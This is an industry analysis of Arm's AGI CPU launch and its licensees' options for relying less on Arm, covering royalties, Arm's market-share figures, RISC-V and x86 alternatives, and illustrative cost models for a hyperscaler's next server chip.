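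Oracle, an Ampere customer, is the clearest case of Arm selling to a licensee's customer. Its first Arm-based cloud servers used Ampere's 80-core Altra processor, according to Arm's announcement at the time (Bergey, *More Choice in Cloud Computing*). Oracle joined the AGI CPU's list of customers in June 2026, which *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem* (Awad) puts at two months after the launch. It plans to rent out servers with the chip from autumn 2027, according to *甲骨文雲2027年將推Arm AGI CPU 安謀晶片雲端市佔躍升* (吳, 2026). The AGI CPU will be Oracle's third Arm option, alongside processors from Ampere and Nvidia.

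Ampere therefore has a new competitor at Oracle, though Oracle is still its customer. SoftBank owns Ampere and controls Arm, so Ampere's reaction would be a poor guide to how other licensees might react. An independent company in its position would have more reason to complain.

Fujitsu, which designs its own Arm-based server processors, has even cooperated with Arm on the AGI CPU. Uko reports that Fujitsu helped develop the test method that Arm published in October. This shared method tests CPUs on agents' work and could also help Fujitsu sell its own processors, so Fujitsu's help does not show that it welcomes Arm's chip.

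### Amazon, Google and Microsoft have kept building

Microsoft's Cobalt 200 is the closest equivalent to the AGI CPU that a licensee has built for itself. It has 132 Neoverse V3 cores, four fewer than the largest version of Arm's chip. heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200* notes that it has only 3% more cores than its predecessor, and attributes much of the promised 50% performance gain to the stronger type of core. Microsoft opened an early preview to customers at its Build conference (Microsoft, 2026). The processor was generally available to rent by 17 November, according to Arm's article *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026).

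Microsoft would gain little by buying the AGI CPU for work its own Cobalt 200 does. It has already paid to design the Cobalt 200, which uses the same cores, and each additional chip costs it only manufacturing and a royalty, while the AGI CPU's price also has to cover Arm's profit.

Google now uses its Axion processors for ordinary cloud work and to direct its newest TPUs, its own AI accelerators. In November Arm publicised its work with Google on designing systems around a new accelerator, the TPU 8i Max. Awad told investors that a company building its own CPU usually wants an advantage for its whole system. Google is a good example because it designs both the accelerator and the processor that directs it.

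Amazon, an Arm licensee, plans to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents, the same kind of work the AGI CPU is for. Meta, the AGI CPU's lead customer, has agreed to use cores on that scale. About 147,000 AGI CPUs would provide 20 million cores and, at $2,000 each, would cost almost $300 million. Meta may have chosen Graviton5 because it wanted capacity sooner than Arm could deliver it, or in places where Amazon already had data centers.

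None of the three has publicly changed course since March. Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026), published a week after the launch, forecasts that they will go further in the same direction. It predicts that by 2029, 90% of servers built around custom accelerators such as Google's will use Arm-based CPUs, mostly designed by the cloud companies themselves. Arm would earn royalties on all of those CPUs, but many would be in servers that could otherwise have used the AGI CPU.

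### Broadcom and Marvell could lose design work

Broadcom and Marvell both sell design services, and a cloud company that licenses a compute subsystem may hire one of them to finish the chip and get it manufactured. If the company buys an AGI CPU instead, it doesn't need that service. Meta, for example, chose the AGI CPU when it could have licensed a subsystem.

The damage to these firms is probably small so far. Much of their custom work is on accelerators and networking chips, which the AGI CPU does not replace. Many of Arm's buyers, such as Cloudflare, would never have commissioned a processor. Arm has also created some work of this kind by using an outside design-services firm for its own chip.

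Neither Broadcom nor Marvell appears to have announced any change in its dealings with Arm. A lost contract of this type would be hard to detect from outside, since the customer would never place the order.

### Phone and PC chipmakers are waiting

Arm does not sell a phone or PC chip, so Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm face no competition from it in those markets. At the investor session, Kevin Cassidy of Rosenblatt Securities asked why making chips would be a good idea for the cloud but not for personal devices and other equipment outside data centers. "Could be a good idea," Haas replied, adding that Arm was talking only about what it had announced that day.

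Haas did not rule out a phone chip, though he was not announcing a plan and later said phones were well served. A phone chipmaker negotiating a licence that may last ten years still has to consider what Arm might sell by the end of it.

So far these companies have kept buying. On the July call, Child said that customers including handset makers, some of the largest hyperscalers, and companies in cars and robotics had renewed long-term licences between April and June. Computers with Arm-based processors made up about 20% of worldwide PC shipments by November, according to 凤凰网.

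### What 53 companies said about the launch

Arm's launch announcement lists 53 organisations as supporters. Most are not licensees with a competing server chip, and many hope to make money from the AGI CPU.

| Supporters | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Launch customers | 9 | Meta, OpenAI, SAP |
| Server makers | 3 | Lenovo, Supermicro |
| Suppliers of manufacturing, packaging, testing, memory and design tools | 12 | TSMC, Amkor, Micron, Synopsys |
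| Software companies | 12 | Canonical, MongoDB, Red Hat |
| Companies with their own Arm-based server CPUs | 4 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Others | 13 | Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, MediaTek, Oracle |

A memory maker has an obvious reason to be enthusiastic, since every server with an AGI CPU needs memory. The statements Arm published from the four companies with their own server CPUs are more informative, and the companies worded them carefully.

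Amazon's James Hamilton wrote about Graviton, which supplied most of the computing capacity that Amazon added in 2025, and Huang recalled nearly two decades of working with Arm. Neither mentioned the AGI CPU. Google praised Axion first, then described the AGI CPU's benefits as "across the industry" rather than to Google itself. Microsoft welcomed the AGI CPU and Arm's "ongoing CSS investments" in the same sentence. Cobalt depends on those compute subsystems (CSS), so Microsoft had good reason to mention them just as Arm was starting to spend money on its own chip.

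J.P. Morgan's Harlan Sur counts MediaTek among the companies bringing Arm-based data center chips to market. MediaTek also did not mention the AGI CPU, and praised Arm's "robust, open ecosystem" instead. Broadcom expected the chip to open Arm's technology to a broad range of customers, and Marvell wrote of "a new set of customers". Both descriptions suit a design-services firm, which would not want its existing customers to replace their custom processors with Arm's chip.

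The companies that gave these statements were willing to appear beside Arm on launch day, which a badly offended licensee would probably have refused to do. Any of them may still have criticised Arm in private, since a company that will need Arm's next core has little to gain by doing so in Arm's press material.

Qualcomm, Apple and Ampere are missing from the list. Qualcomm was suing Arm at the time. Apple has an architecture licence and its own cores, and may have seen no reason to comment on a chip it doesn't need. Absence from the list is weak evidence of disapproval, because Fujitsu is also absent and it worked with Arm a few months later. In March, Oracle called the chip an important milestone without committing to buy it, but by June it was a customer.

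### Do seven suppliers already cover the market?

Sur had argued at the investor session that seven suppliers already covered the market. Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek were bringing Arm-based server CPUs to the open market, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were designing their own.

A company like SAP, which wants a processor in its own data center, has only three possible suppliers on this list, because the last four companies don't sell their server chips. When Sur asked his question, Vera was not yet generally available and Qualcomm had not yet announced the Dragonfly. Arm was right that such buyers had few choices in March 2026, but they will have more by the time Arm can deliver large numbers of chips.

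Awad added that well over 10,000 customers used Neoverse processors in the cloud and wanted to run the same software on their own premises. He called the AGI CPU "really the only offering that sits in that category". Whether that is true depends partly on whether he meant only Neoverse processors. Nvidia designed its own cores for Vera, and Qualcomm also designs its own, so neither company's chips count as Neoverse, although both run programs written for Arm. Customers whose software is finely tuned for Neoverse may care about the difference, but many others will not. Even if he meant only Neoverse processors, companies could also buy Ampere's older Altra, which has Neoverse cores, for their own data centers.

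Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked whether Arm might lose royalties if a customer bought its chip instead of Nvidia's. Awad answered that companies design their own CPUs to suit a particular system or accelerator, whereas the AGI CPU is for buyers who want a general-purpose processor. That describes Google and Axion well, but it doesn't answer Seymore's question about Nvidia, which now offers Vera to buyers who may not want its accelerators.

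Haas based his argument on the size of the market instead. He found it telling that people were discussing channel conflict (a supplier competing with the companies that sell its technology) "when a month ago neither products exist". But two new products can compete for the same order, and losing an order will hurt a seller more once chips are no longer scarce.

In June The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm’s in-house AGI CPU* took the opposite view, arguing that Arm was selling to the buyers its licensees hoped to win. Oracle's use of the chip supports that view, since Oracle already rented out Ampere's and Nvidia's processors. But Oracle did not drop those processors, and Arm will presumably keep earning royalties on new ones.

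ByteDance fits less easily with Arm's argument that it serves buyers who will not build their own chips. According to The Next Web, the company has its own CPU program, with one Arm design and one RISC-V design. It may use the AGI CPU until its own processor is ready, or for different work. Haas told investors that some companies with very capable design teams still buy Arm-based chips from others. If many buyers are like ByteDance, Arm's chip customers will be harder to distinguish from its licensees, and some may buy its chips only temporarily.

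### Arm's share at the largest hyperscalers

Arm's most frequently quoted evidence of licensees' commitment is its share of servers at the top hyperscalers, which Arm puts at 15% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, and expects to reach 60% or more by the end of 2026. Arm has not published its full method or a list of the companies it includes.

Arm has changed how it describes its share of computing at the top hyperscalers. In early 2025 it predicted, in Awad's *Half of the Compute Shipped to Top Hyperscalers in 2025*, that close to half of the "compute shipped" to them that year would use its architecture. Late that year, O'Driscoll's *How Arm is redefining compute through the converged AI data center* reported that three quarters of confirmed shipments were in line with the forecast. But in its November 2025 shareholder letter, Arm referred to its share of "CPUs deployed", and a year later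 it called the same measure a share of servers.

All these versions seem to describe the servers hyperscalers added in a year, not all the servers they had running. If servers last five years and the number in use stays constant, a company replaces a fifth of them each year. Even if every replacement in 2025 had used an Arm processor, Arm's share of all servers in use would have risen by at most 20 percentage points, from 15% to 35%. Hyperscalers are expanding, which allows a faster rise, but an increase from 15% to over 50% in one year is much easier to explain if the figures are shares of new equipment. Some coverage, including 吳's article, nevertheless describes Arm's chips as powering more than half of the servers at these companies.

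Arm's share also depends on whether it counts processors, cores or some measure of computing power. Semiconductor Engineering estimated that the four largest hyperscalers each bought about 2.5 million x86 server processors a year in late 2024, or ten million together. If 15% of their new processors that year were Arm-based, they also bought about 1.8 million Arm processors. For Arm to reach half of their new processors in 2025 without a drop in x86 purchases, they would have needed to buy ten million Arm processors, more than five times as many as in 2024.

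That is hard to reconcile with Arm's other figures. By July 2026 licensees were shipping about 670 million Neoverse cores a year to all customers. At 100 cores per processor, that is 6.7 million processors a year, and shipments during most of 2025 were probably lower. The hyperscalers may have bought many fewer x86 processors, or the Arm chips may have averaged fewer than 100 cores. Arm may also be counting cores or computing power rather than processors, as its original word "compute" would allow. An Arm chip with many cores would then count for more than an older x86 chip with few.

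Arm bases its 60% forecast on growth in Nvidia's platforms as well as in Axion, Graviton and Cobalt. A hyperscaler that orders Nvidia's accelerators in a system with an Nvidia CPU adds to Arm's share, even if it chose the system for the accelerators and didn't much care which instruction set the CPU used. The effect is probably larger in figures based on revenue, because a server full of accelerators costs far more than an ordinary one, and the accelerators account for most of the difference. IDC, a market research firm, put Arm-based servers at about 45% of server revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 吳.

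Arm's growth is real. Its data center royalties, which it collects on chips that licensees report, have doubled. But the share figure combines cloud companies that chose to design Arm processors with buyers of Nvidia's accelerators, and only the first group has made a long-term decision about Arm.

### Decisions made before the launch

The processors behind this growth predate the AGI CPU. Amazon introduced Graviton5 in late 2025, and Microsoft announced Cobalt 200 around the same time. Well before the launch, Awad said in an interview for CRN's *How Arm Is Winning Over AWS, Google, Microsoft And Nvidia* that he had underestimated how committed the hyperscalers were.

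If a cloud company decided in April 2026 not to use Arm's technology in its next processor, and the new chip took three years to develop, it would reach data centers in 2029. Until then the company would keep installing its current Arm processors, perhaps in growing numbers, and paying royalties on them. Arm's share could therefore reach 60% in 2026 even if every large licensee had begun planning to leave.

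Rapid spending makes the signal weaker still. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by 78% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro figures that Arm quoted in August. If spending on CPUs had risen at the same rate, a supplier with a constant share would have grown by 78% too. Arm's data center royalties grew by about 100% or a little more, so the expansion of the market could account for most of the increase. (The comparison is rough, because the spending includes buildings and accelerators, and royalties follow their own timetable.)

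The licences that hyperscalers and handset makers renewed between April and June are better evidence, because these companies signed knowing that Arm would sell chips. Arm's annualised contract value, which spreads its licence deals over their terms, was up 13% in June and 12% in September, to $1.79 billion. This growth is steadier than the 50% jump in quarterly licence revenue and depends less on when customers sign. The figure gives no sign that licensees as a group have begun to withdraw.

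A company may renew its licence because it trusts Arm and wants its next designs, or because it distrusts Arm and wants to fix its prices and access before Arm has more chips of its own to protect, then use the extra time to develop an alternative. Arm has not disclosed the terms or named the companies that renewed, so outsiders can't tell which motive applies. A licence to future designs also doesn't normally oblige the licensee to build anything with them.

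## What it would take for a licensee to rely less on Arm

A cloud company that builds its server processors from an Arm subsystem depends on Arm for the cores and for the instruction set its software runs on. If it designed its own cores, it would still need the instruction set. Moving to x86 or RISC-V would end both dependencies, but the company could only buy x86 processors, not design them, and RISC-V server processors are still far behind.

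The table lists the four options from easiest to hardest. The times for the last two are estimates.

| | Time until it helps | Main cost | Still owed to Arm | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a longer licence | Months | Licence fees | Fees and royalties | Several large licensees in 2026 |
| Buy x86 processors | Months, if supply allows | Intel's or AMD's profit on each chip | Nothing on those chips | Most cloud companies, for some of their servers |
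| Design Arm-compatible cores | Four to five years | Hundreds of engineers | A lower royalty | Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm |
| Move to RISC-V | Five years or more | Engineers and software work | Nothing on those chips | No hyperscaler is known to have done it for its main servers |

### Signing early, with an alternative in hand

Before its current terms expire, a licensee can negotiate with Arm over which future designs a new licence will cover, how long it will last and what the royalty will be. Child told investors that customers typically pay higher rates when they move to newer Arm technology, so a licensee that expects Arm to demand tougher terms later has reason to fix its rates now. That may be one reason several large licensees renewed between April and June 2026.

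A long licence protects the licensee's price and access, but it can't guarantee that Arm's next core will be good or that Arm's engineers will answer questions quickly. And Arm will offer better terms only if it believes the licensee could leave.

Suppose a licensee pays Arm $100 million a year, and switching to something else would cost it the equivalent of $150 million a year. Arm could raise its price to $140 million without losing the licensee. If the licensee spends a few years preparing and cuts the cost of switching to $110 million, Arm can't charge much more than that. The preparation could save the licensee up to $30 million a year even if it never leaves Arm, so a small RISC-V team can be worth paying for without producing a server chip.

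### Buying x86 processors again

The quickest way to use less of Arm's technology is to buy more x86 processors from Intel or AMD, which cloud companies still use in many of their servers. But Intel and AMD don't license the x86 instruction set as widely as Arm licenses its own, so a cloud company can't simply redesign its Arm-based chip for x86. It would have to give up its own chip and pay full price for one from Intel or AMD.

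A licensee that did this would lose much of what it gained by designing processors. The cloud companies claim that their Arm-based chips give 30% to 40% more performance for the money, according to The Next Platform's *Meta Buys Rivos To Accelerate Compute Engine Engineering*. Google claims up to 65% for Axion. Part of this advantage probably comes from not paying a chip company's profit margin, rather than from the instruction set.

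In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to build x86 data center processors customised for Nvidia's AI systems. This arrangement falls between designing an x86 chip and buying a standard one, and it lets Nvidia serve customers whose software still needs x86. The agreement came six months before Arm launched the AGI CPU, so it was not a response to that chip, and Nvidia went on to sell its Arm-based Vera. But the deal gives Nvidia a second source of CPUs if its relations with Arm worsen. Few other companies are important enough to Intel to get a similar deal.

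### Designing cores that run Arm's instructions

A company that wants to replace Arm's cores but keep its software needs an architecture licence and a team that can design a fast core. The team plans how the core will fetch, reorder and carry out instructions, writes the design, then spends many months testing it against Arm's specification. The company must also design or buy the interconnect and other parts that come with a compute subsystem.

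Qualcomm's experience gives an idea of the time and cost. It paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, and the first laptops with the resulting cores went on sale in 2024, five years after Nuvia was founded. The server chip that Nuvia set out to build has taken much longer. Mujtaba (2026), in *Qualcomm Claims Single-Core Leadership for Its First Server CPU, the Dragonfly C1000*, reports that it will have more than 250 of Qualcomm's own cores and is due to enter production in the second half of 2028. Qualcomm put laptops and phones first, so a cloud company that needed only a server chip could probably move faster.

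In 2017, well before the C1000, Qualcomm launched an Arm-based server CPU called the Centriq 2400. Qualcomm designed the cores itself, but it abandoned the business soon afterwards. A company can therefore spend years on a working core and still not find enough buyers. A hyperscaler runs less risk of this because it is its own customer.

This time Qualcomm has a large buyer. In June 2026 it announced that it would supply Meta with several generations of data center CPUs, according to Hartware's *Qualcomm and Meta Announce Strategic Multi-Generation Agreement on Data Center CPUs* (2026). Meta will then have Arm-based processors from Arm and Qualcomm, as well as the Graviton5 cores it uses at Amazon. It can use the competition among these suppliers to bargain for better terms, though Arm supplies the instruction set for all three.

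To rely less on Arm, a cloud company would have to design its own cores instead of using Arm's, as Nvidia has done. Nvidia's Grace server CPU used Arm's Neoverse cores, but its successor, Vera, uses cores that Nvidia designed. Nvidia had designed Arm-compatible cores before, however, while most cloud companies would have to hire a core design team or buy a company that has one.

A licensee that buys a design team may not keep it. Converge Digest reports that three of Nuvia's leaders have since founded Nuvacore, which is developing a general-purpose CPU for data centers. If Nuvacore succeeds, it could give cloud companies another source of processors without their needing their own team to design cores.

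A company with its own cores would not need Arm's next Neoverse core, but it would still owe Arm a royalty and depend on it for test tools like those Qualcomm went to court over.

### What is free about RISC-V

RISC-V is a published list of instructions, and anyone may, without paying for a licence, design a processor that carries them out. But a company that designs its own RISC-V core needs much the same engineers, and about as many years, as one that designs an Arm-compatible core.

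A licensee can also license a finished RISC-V core from another company, as it would from Arm. SiFive, an American company, charges licence fees and royalties for its RISC-V cores, according to Sacra's *Large Customer Pullback Threatens SiFive*. Even Rivos, a start-up that designed its own RISC-V processors, bought a small core from the Taiwanese company Andes to act as a controller.

Companies that already design their own cores, such as Qualcomm, would save the largest share of what they pay Arm by switching to RISC-V. They pay Arm mainly for the instruction set, which RISC-V would replace at no charge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pay Arm for core designs, which they would have to replace as well.

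### RISC-V servers in 2026

SiFive introduced its BigSky server in August 2026. *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers* (Li, 2026) describes it as a platform on which hyperscalers and software companies can adapt and tune their programs for RISC-V. It has 32 cores and 256 gigabytes of memory (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). The cores run at 2 GHz (ServerNews, 2026, *SiFive представила первый RISC-V-сервер BigSky SF-2U870*).

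Multiplying cores by clock speed gives 64 GHz for BigSky and 476 GHz for the 136-core AGI CPU, more than seven times as much. This comparison is rough because cores differ in how much they do per clock cycle, and the AGI CPU may not hold its top speed on every core at once. Still, BigSky is clearly a machine for preparing software, not a replacement for a current cloud server.

Companies are developing faster RISC-V chips. NextSilicon, which makes processors for scientific computing, plans a server chip with 64 or 128 cores at 3.4 GHz, according to StorageNewsletter's *NextSilicon to Productize Arbel RISC-V Core Into 64-Core Enterprise Processor* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AheadComputing lands $30M to build RISC-V processors for AI data centers* (2026) reports that the start-up AheadComputing, which is also designing data center processors, had raised $53 million by January 2026. Arm spends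 about that much on research and development each week.

Arm's success has made it harder for companies that design RISC-V server cores to find customers. xpu.pub (2026) argues that interest in RISC-V servers cooled as Nvidia, Qualcomm and the hyperscalers adopted Arm, even while more companies were designing cores for them. It adds that a single order from a hyperscaler could make NextSilicon a viable supplier. Interest in RISC-V servers could recover if Arm treated its licensees badly.

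The basic software is more mature than the hardware. BigSky's cores follow RVA23, a standard that specifies which of RISC-V's optional features a chip must include, so that one version of a program can run on chips from different makers. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 98% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can be built for RISC-V. But a program that builds without errors may still run slowly if nobody has tuned it for the new cores.

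A RISC-V processor also needs software to direct AI accelerators. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would bring CUDA, its software for programming accelerators, to RISC-V processors, and Li lists CUDA among BigSky's features. In September 2026, SiFive and AMD showed AMD's equivalent, ROCm, running a small AI model on BigSky with AMD accelerators, according to ServerNews' *SiFive и AMD займутся оптимизацией ROCm для RISC-V* (2026). Nvidia and AMD gain from supporting RISC-V even if few customers choose it, because they can sell accelerators to those that do.

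### What Qualcomm and Meta did with their RISC-V start-ups

In December 2025, Qualcomm bought Ventana Micro Systems, which was designing RISC-V server processors. The companies did not disclose the price, according to CRN Asia's *Qualcomm acquires RISC-V chip designer Ventana to boost CPU efforts*. Qualcomm (2025) said the team would complement its work on RISC-V and its Oryon cores. Six months later, Qualcomm announced a server chip with Oryon cores, which run Arm's instructions. The acquisition has given Qualcomm RISC-V engineers and made a threat to leave Arm more believable, but Qualcomm has not announced a RISC-V server product.

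Meta's MTIA accelerators contain small RISC-V cores, and The Next Platform wrote in 2025 that Meta wanted to skip Arm and use RISC-V for its future processors. Meta signed an agreement to buy Rivos that autumn, as its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), confirmed.

Meta's purchase of Rivos has gone badly so far, according to Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*. They report that Meta paid more than $2.5 billion, mainly to get Rivos's accelerator team, and then cancelled the chip that was to use the team's design. Meta also laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers who had joined. The design of a new chip with Rivos technology should be ready for manufacture in 2028, but some people at Meta doubt that the project will survive.

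Meta's problems seem to have had more to do with its management than with RISC-V. But Meta, which perhaps wanted to avoid Arm more than any other company did, spent $2.5 billion on a RISC-V start-up and within nine months announced server CPUs from both Arm and Qualcomm.

### How much work Google's move to Arm took

Google has been adapting its x86 programs to run on Arm as well, and its experience is the best public measure of what it takes to change instruction sets. It started with a few of its largest programs, including the database Spanner, and a small team worked closely with the engineers responsible for each.

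That approach could not cover Google's 100,000-plus applications. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* covers roughly the first 30,000 packages. A December 2026 update to Ranganathan and Dobson (2025), in *At Google, the future is multiarch*, puts the number at about 60,000, which together use around 75% of the computing time on Google's server CPUs.

For each program, engineers first build an Arm version and fix the tests that fail. They then set up Google's systems to keep building and testing both versions. Next, they run the Arm version on a few machines and move more work to it if nothing goes wrong. An automatic monitor compares the two versions. If the Arm version crashes more often, for example, the monitor takes it off the Arm machines and tries again 30 days later.

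Christopher and colleagues analysed 38,156 changes in Google's move to Arm and found that only 1% adapted code to Arm, while 84% updated build or configuration files. Many were a single line that made Google's systems build an Arm version. One engineer described most of the difficulty as "configs and boring stuff", although Google's engineers had expected trouble with the program code itself.

The changes came to about 700,000 lines, or roughly 23 per package. Even changes this small are expensive if people make them one by one. *Taming the Variants*, a paper on testing at Google, estimates that an expert originally needed hours to change the configuration of a single project. At four hours each, 100,000 projects would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of one engineer's work, which would cost $80 million at $400,000 a year.

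Moving to RISC-V should take Google less work than moving to Arm did. Google has already built the tools for testing and releasing several versions of a program, and its engineers have removed many hidden assumptions about x86. It could add RISC-V to this system instead of building a new one.

Google has also kept the x86 versions of its software, and its new applications support both architectures by default. Network World's *Inside Google’s multi-architecture revolution* calls this "hardware neutrality". Arm chips now do a large share of Google's computing, but Google's software doesn't tie the company to Arm as it once did to x86. Google could move much of its own work back to x86 with little new programming.

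Companies that mainly rent out servers have less control over the software that runs on them. Google can see and rebuild all the code for its own services, but Amazon's customers would have to rebuild their own programs or wait for their software suppliers to do it. Customers will switch only if the new servers are clearly cheaper or faster.

### Have AI coding tools made switching cheaper?

AI has made porting software cheaper, though at Google, ordinary scripts that apply the same edit to thousands of files produced 84% of the changes, but only 14% of the changed lines. The scripts can't handle unexpected errors, so Google built an AI agent called CogniPort to fix programs that fail to build or don't pass their tests.

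Google tested the agent by undoing 245 changes that engineers had made during the migration and asking it to repair the programs. It succeeded in 30% of cases in 2025. With newer models it succeeded in 73.5%, according to the December 2026 update.

The test covered only problems that Google could cleanly undo and check automatically. A repair can pass the test and still be wrong. Christopher and colleagues found that the hardest work included code written for one processor's vector instructions (which process many numbers at once), deep changes to improve speed, and faults that require obscure knowledge of a compiler or chip. These make up a small share of the changes but can determine whether a heavily used program runs fast enough to be worth moving.

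Better coding tools make it easier to switch away from Arm as well as to it. They help with a move to x86 immediately, because x86 servers are available. For RISC-V, the lack of fast servers is now probably a bigger obstacle than the software.

### An agreed rate is not an order

Arm's contracts also slow an exit, but less directly than Arm's forecasts might suggest. According to Child, agreed rates cover 85% of expected data center royalties over five years, 95% of those from cars and robots, and 65% of those from phones and other small devices. For FY31 alone, they cover about 60% of all expected royalties.

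These percentages describe the price and don't guarantee how many chips a licensee will make. Suppose a cloud company has agreed to a 10% royalty and Arm expects it to make a million chips worth $1,000 each. Arm forecasts $100 million in royalties and can count all of it as covered by a contract. If the company makes only 400,000 chips and buys x86 processors for the rest of its servers, Arm gets $40 million, which is $60 million less than it forecast, even though the company has kept to the contract.

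An agreed rate makes leaving Arm less urgent for a licensee. Arm can't raise the price of a design the contract covers, and the licensee has often already paid the licence fee. The licensee therefore loses little by waiting to see how Arm behaves, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

A licensee whose rates expire in 2031 will want a working alternative when it negotiates. If developing its own core takes four to five years, it has to start in 2026 or 2027, before it can know how Arm will treat licensees once chips are plentiful.

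### One hyperscaler's next server chip

For its next generation of processors, a hyperscaler that now builds them from an Arm subsystem could take Arm's next subsystem, design its own Arm-compatible core, or design a RISC-V core. The figures below for such a hyperscaler are assumptions chosen to be plausible, since no hyperscaler publishes its own.

- The company will use a million new processors a year for four years. Each costs $1,000 to make, and Arm's royalty on a subsystem is 10% of that, or $100.
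- With its own Arm-compatible core, the company would pay Arm 3%, or $30. With RISC-V it would pay nothing.
- Either core needs 300 engineers for four years at $400,000 a year each, which comes to $480 million.
- Moving the company's software to RISC-V costs $100 million, slightly more than the estimate above for doing Google's configuration work by hand.
- Its own Arm-compatible core would delay the new processor by one year, and RISC-V would delay it by two. In each year of delay, the company buys older processors that do 20% less work. It needs 250,000 more of them, at $1,100 each including the royalty, which adds $275 million.

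| Compared with Arm's next subsystem | Own Arm-compatible core | Own RISC-V core |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties saved | +$280 million | +$400 million |
| Core design | −$480 million | −$480 million |
| Moving software | none | −$100 million |
| Delay | −$275 million | −$550 million |
| Result over the first generation | −$475 million | −$730 million |

Both alternatives lose money, and software is the smallest cost. A larger company would also lose money. At two million processors a year, the royalty savings double, but so does the cost of delay, and the two alternatives lose $470 million and $880 million.

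The second generation looks better because the software has already moved and the team can plan its work to avoid another delay. At a million processors a year, the company would still lose $200 million with its own Arm-compatible core and $80 million with RISC-V. At two million, it would gain $80 million with the Arm-compatible core and $320 million with RISC-V. Only a very large company that expects to keep designing cores for a decade or so has a good financial case for replacing Arm's cores just to save royalties.

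The example also suggests that Arm could raise its rates a lot at renewal before this company would leave on cost alone. At a million processors a year, Arm's royalty would have to rise from 10% to about 22% for the first generation of an Arm-compatible core to break even, assuming the 3% rate stayed the same. For RISC-V, the royalty would have to reach about 28%.

Performance can matter more than royalties in this decision. If the company's own core did 10% more work than Arm's, four million of its processors could replace 4.4 million built on Arm's design. That would save $440 million on processors, compared with $280 million in royalties, and the company would also need fewer servers. This helps explain why Apple and Nvidia design their own cores. It also means that Arm's best protection against losing licensees is to keep its cores good and deliver them on time. If Arm held back a core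 for a year, staying with Arm would delay the company, and designing its own core would look much more attractive.

Returning to x86 would cost this company far more. Arm has said that comparable x86 processors cost just under $2,000. At that price, the company would pay about $900 more per chip, or $3.6 billion over four years, and saving its chip designers' wages would offset only a small part of that. A hyperscaler might buy some more x86 processors to put pressure on Arm, but replacing all its Arm-based chips would make sense only if Intel or AMD offered very large discounts or much faster processors.

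### What could happen by the end of 2028, and what would take longer

Over the next two years, licensees will most likely renew their licences, buy processors from more suppliers and keep enough x86 servers to have an alternative to Arm. Some may start a team to design processor cores or buy a start-up. RISC-V will probably spread first as small controller cores inside other chips, where customers don't have to rebuild their software. Of these changes, only buying more x86 processors could reduce Arm's royalties much before 2029, because a company can do that within months if Intel and AMD have chips to sell.

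A hyperscaler that began designing its own Arm-compatible core after the AGI CPU launch would probably have it in servers in 2030 or 2031. It would then pay Arm a lower royalty rate but would still be a licensee. A similar RISC-V project would probably reach large-scale use in the early 2030s. It could get there sooner if SiFive or another supplier offered a core as fast as Neoverse, because the hyperscaler could license that core and skip most of the design work. A company that started before the launch could also get there sooner. ByteDance, which is reportedly designing a RISC-V chip, may be one such company.
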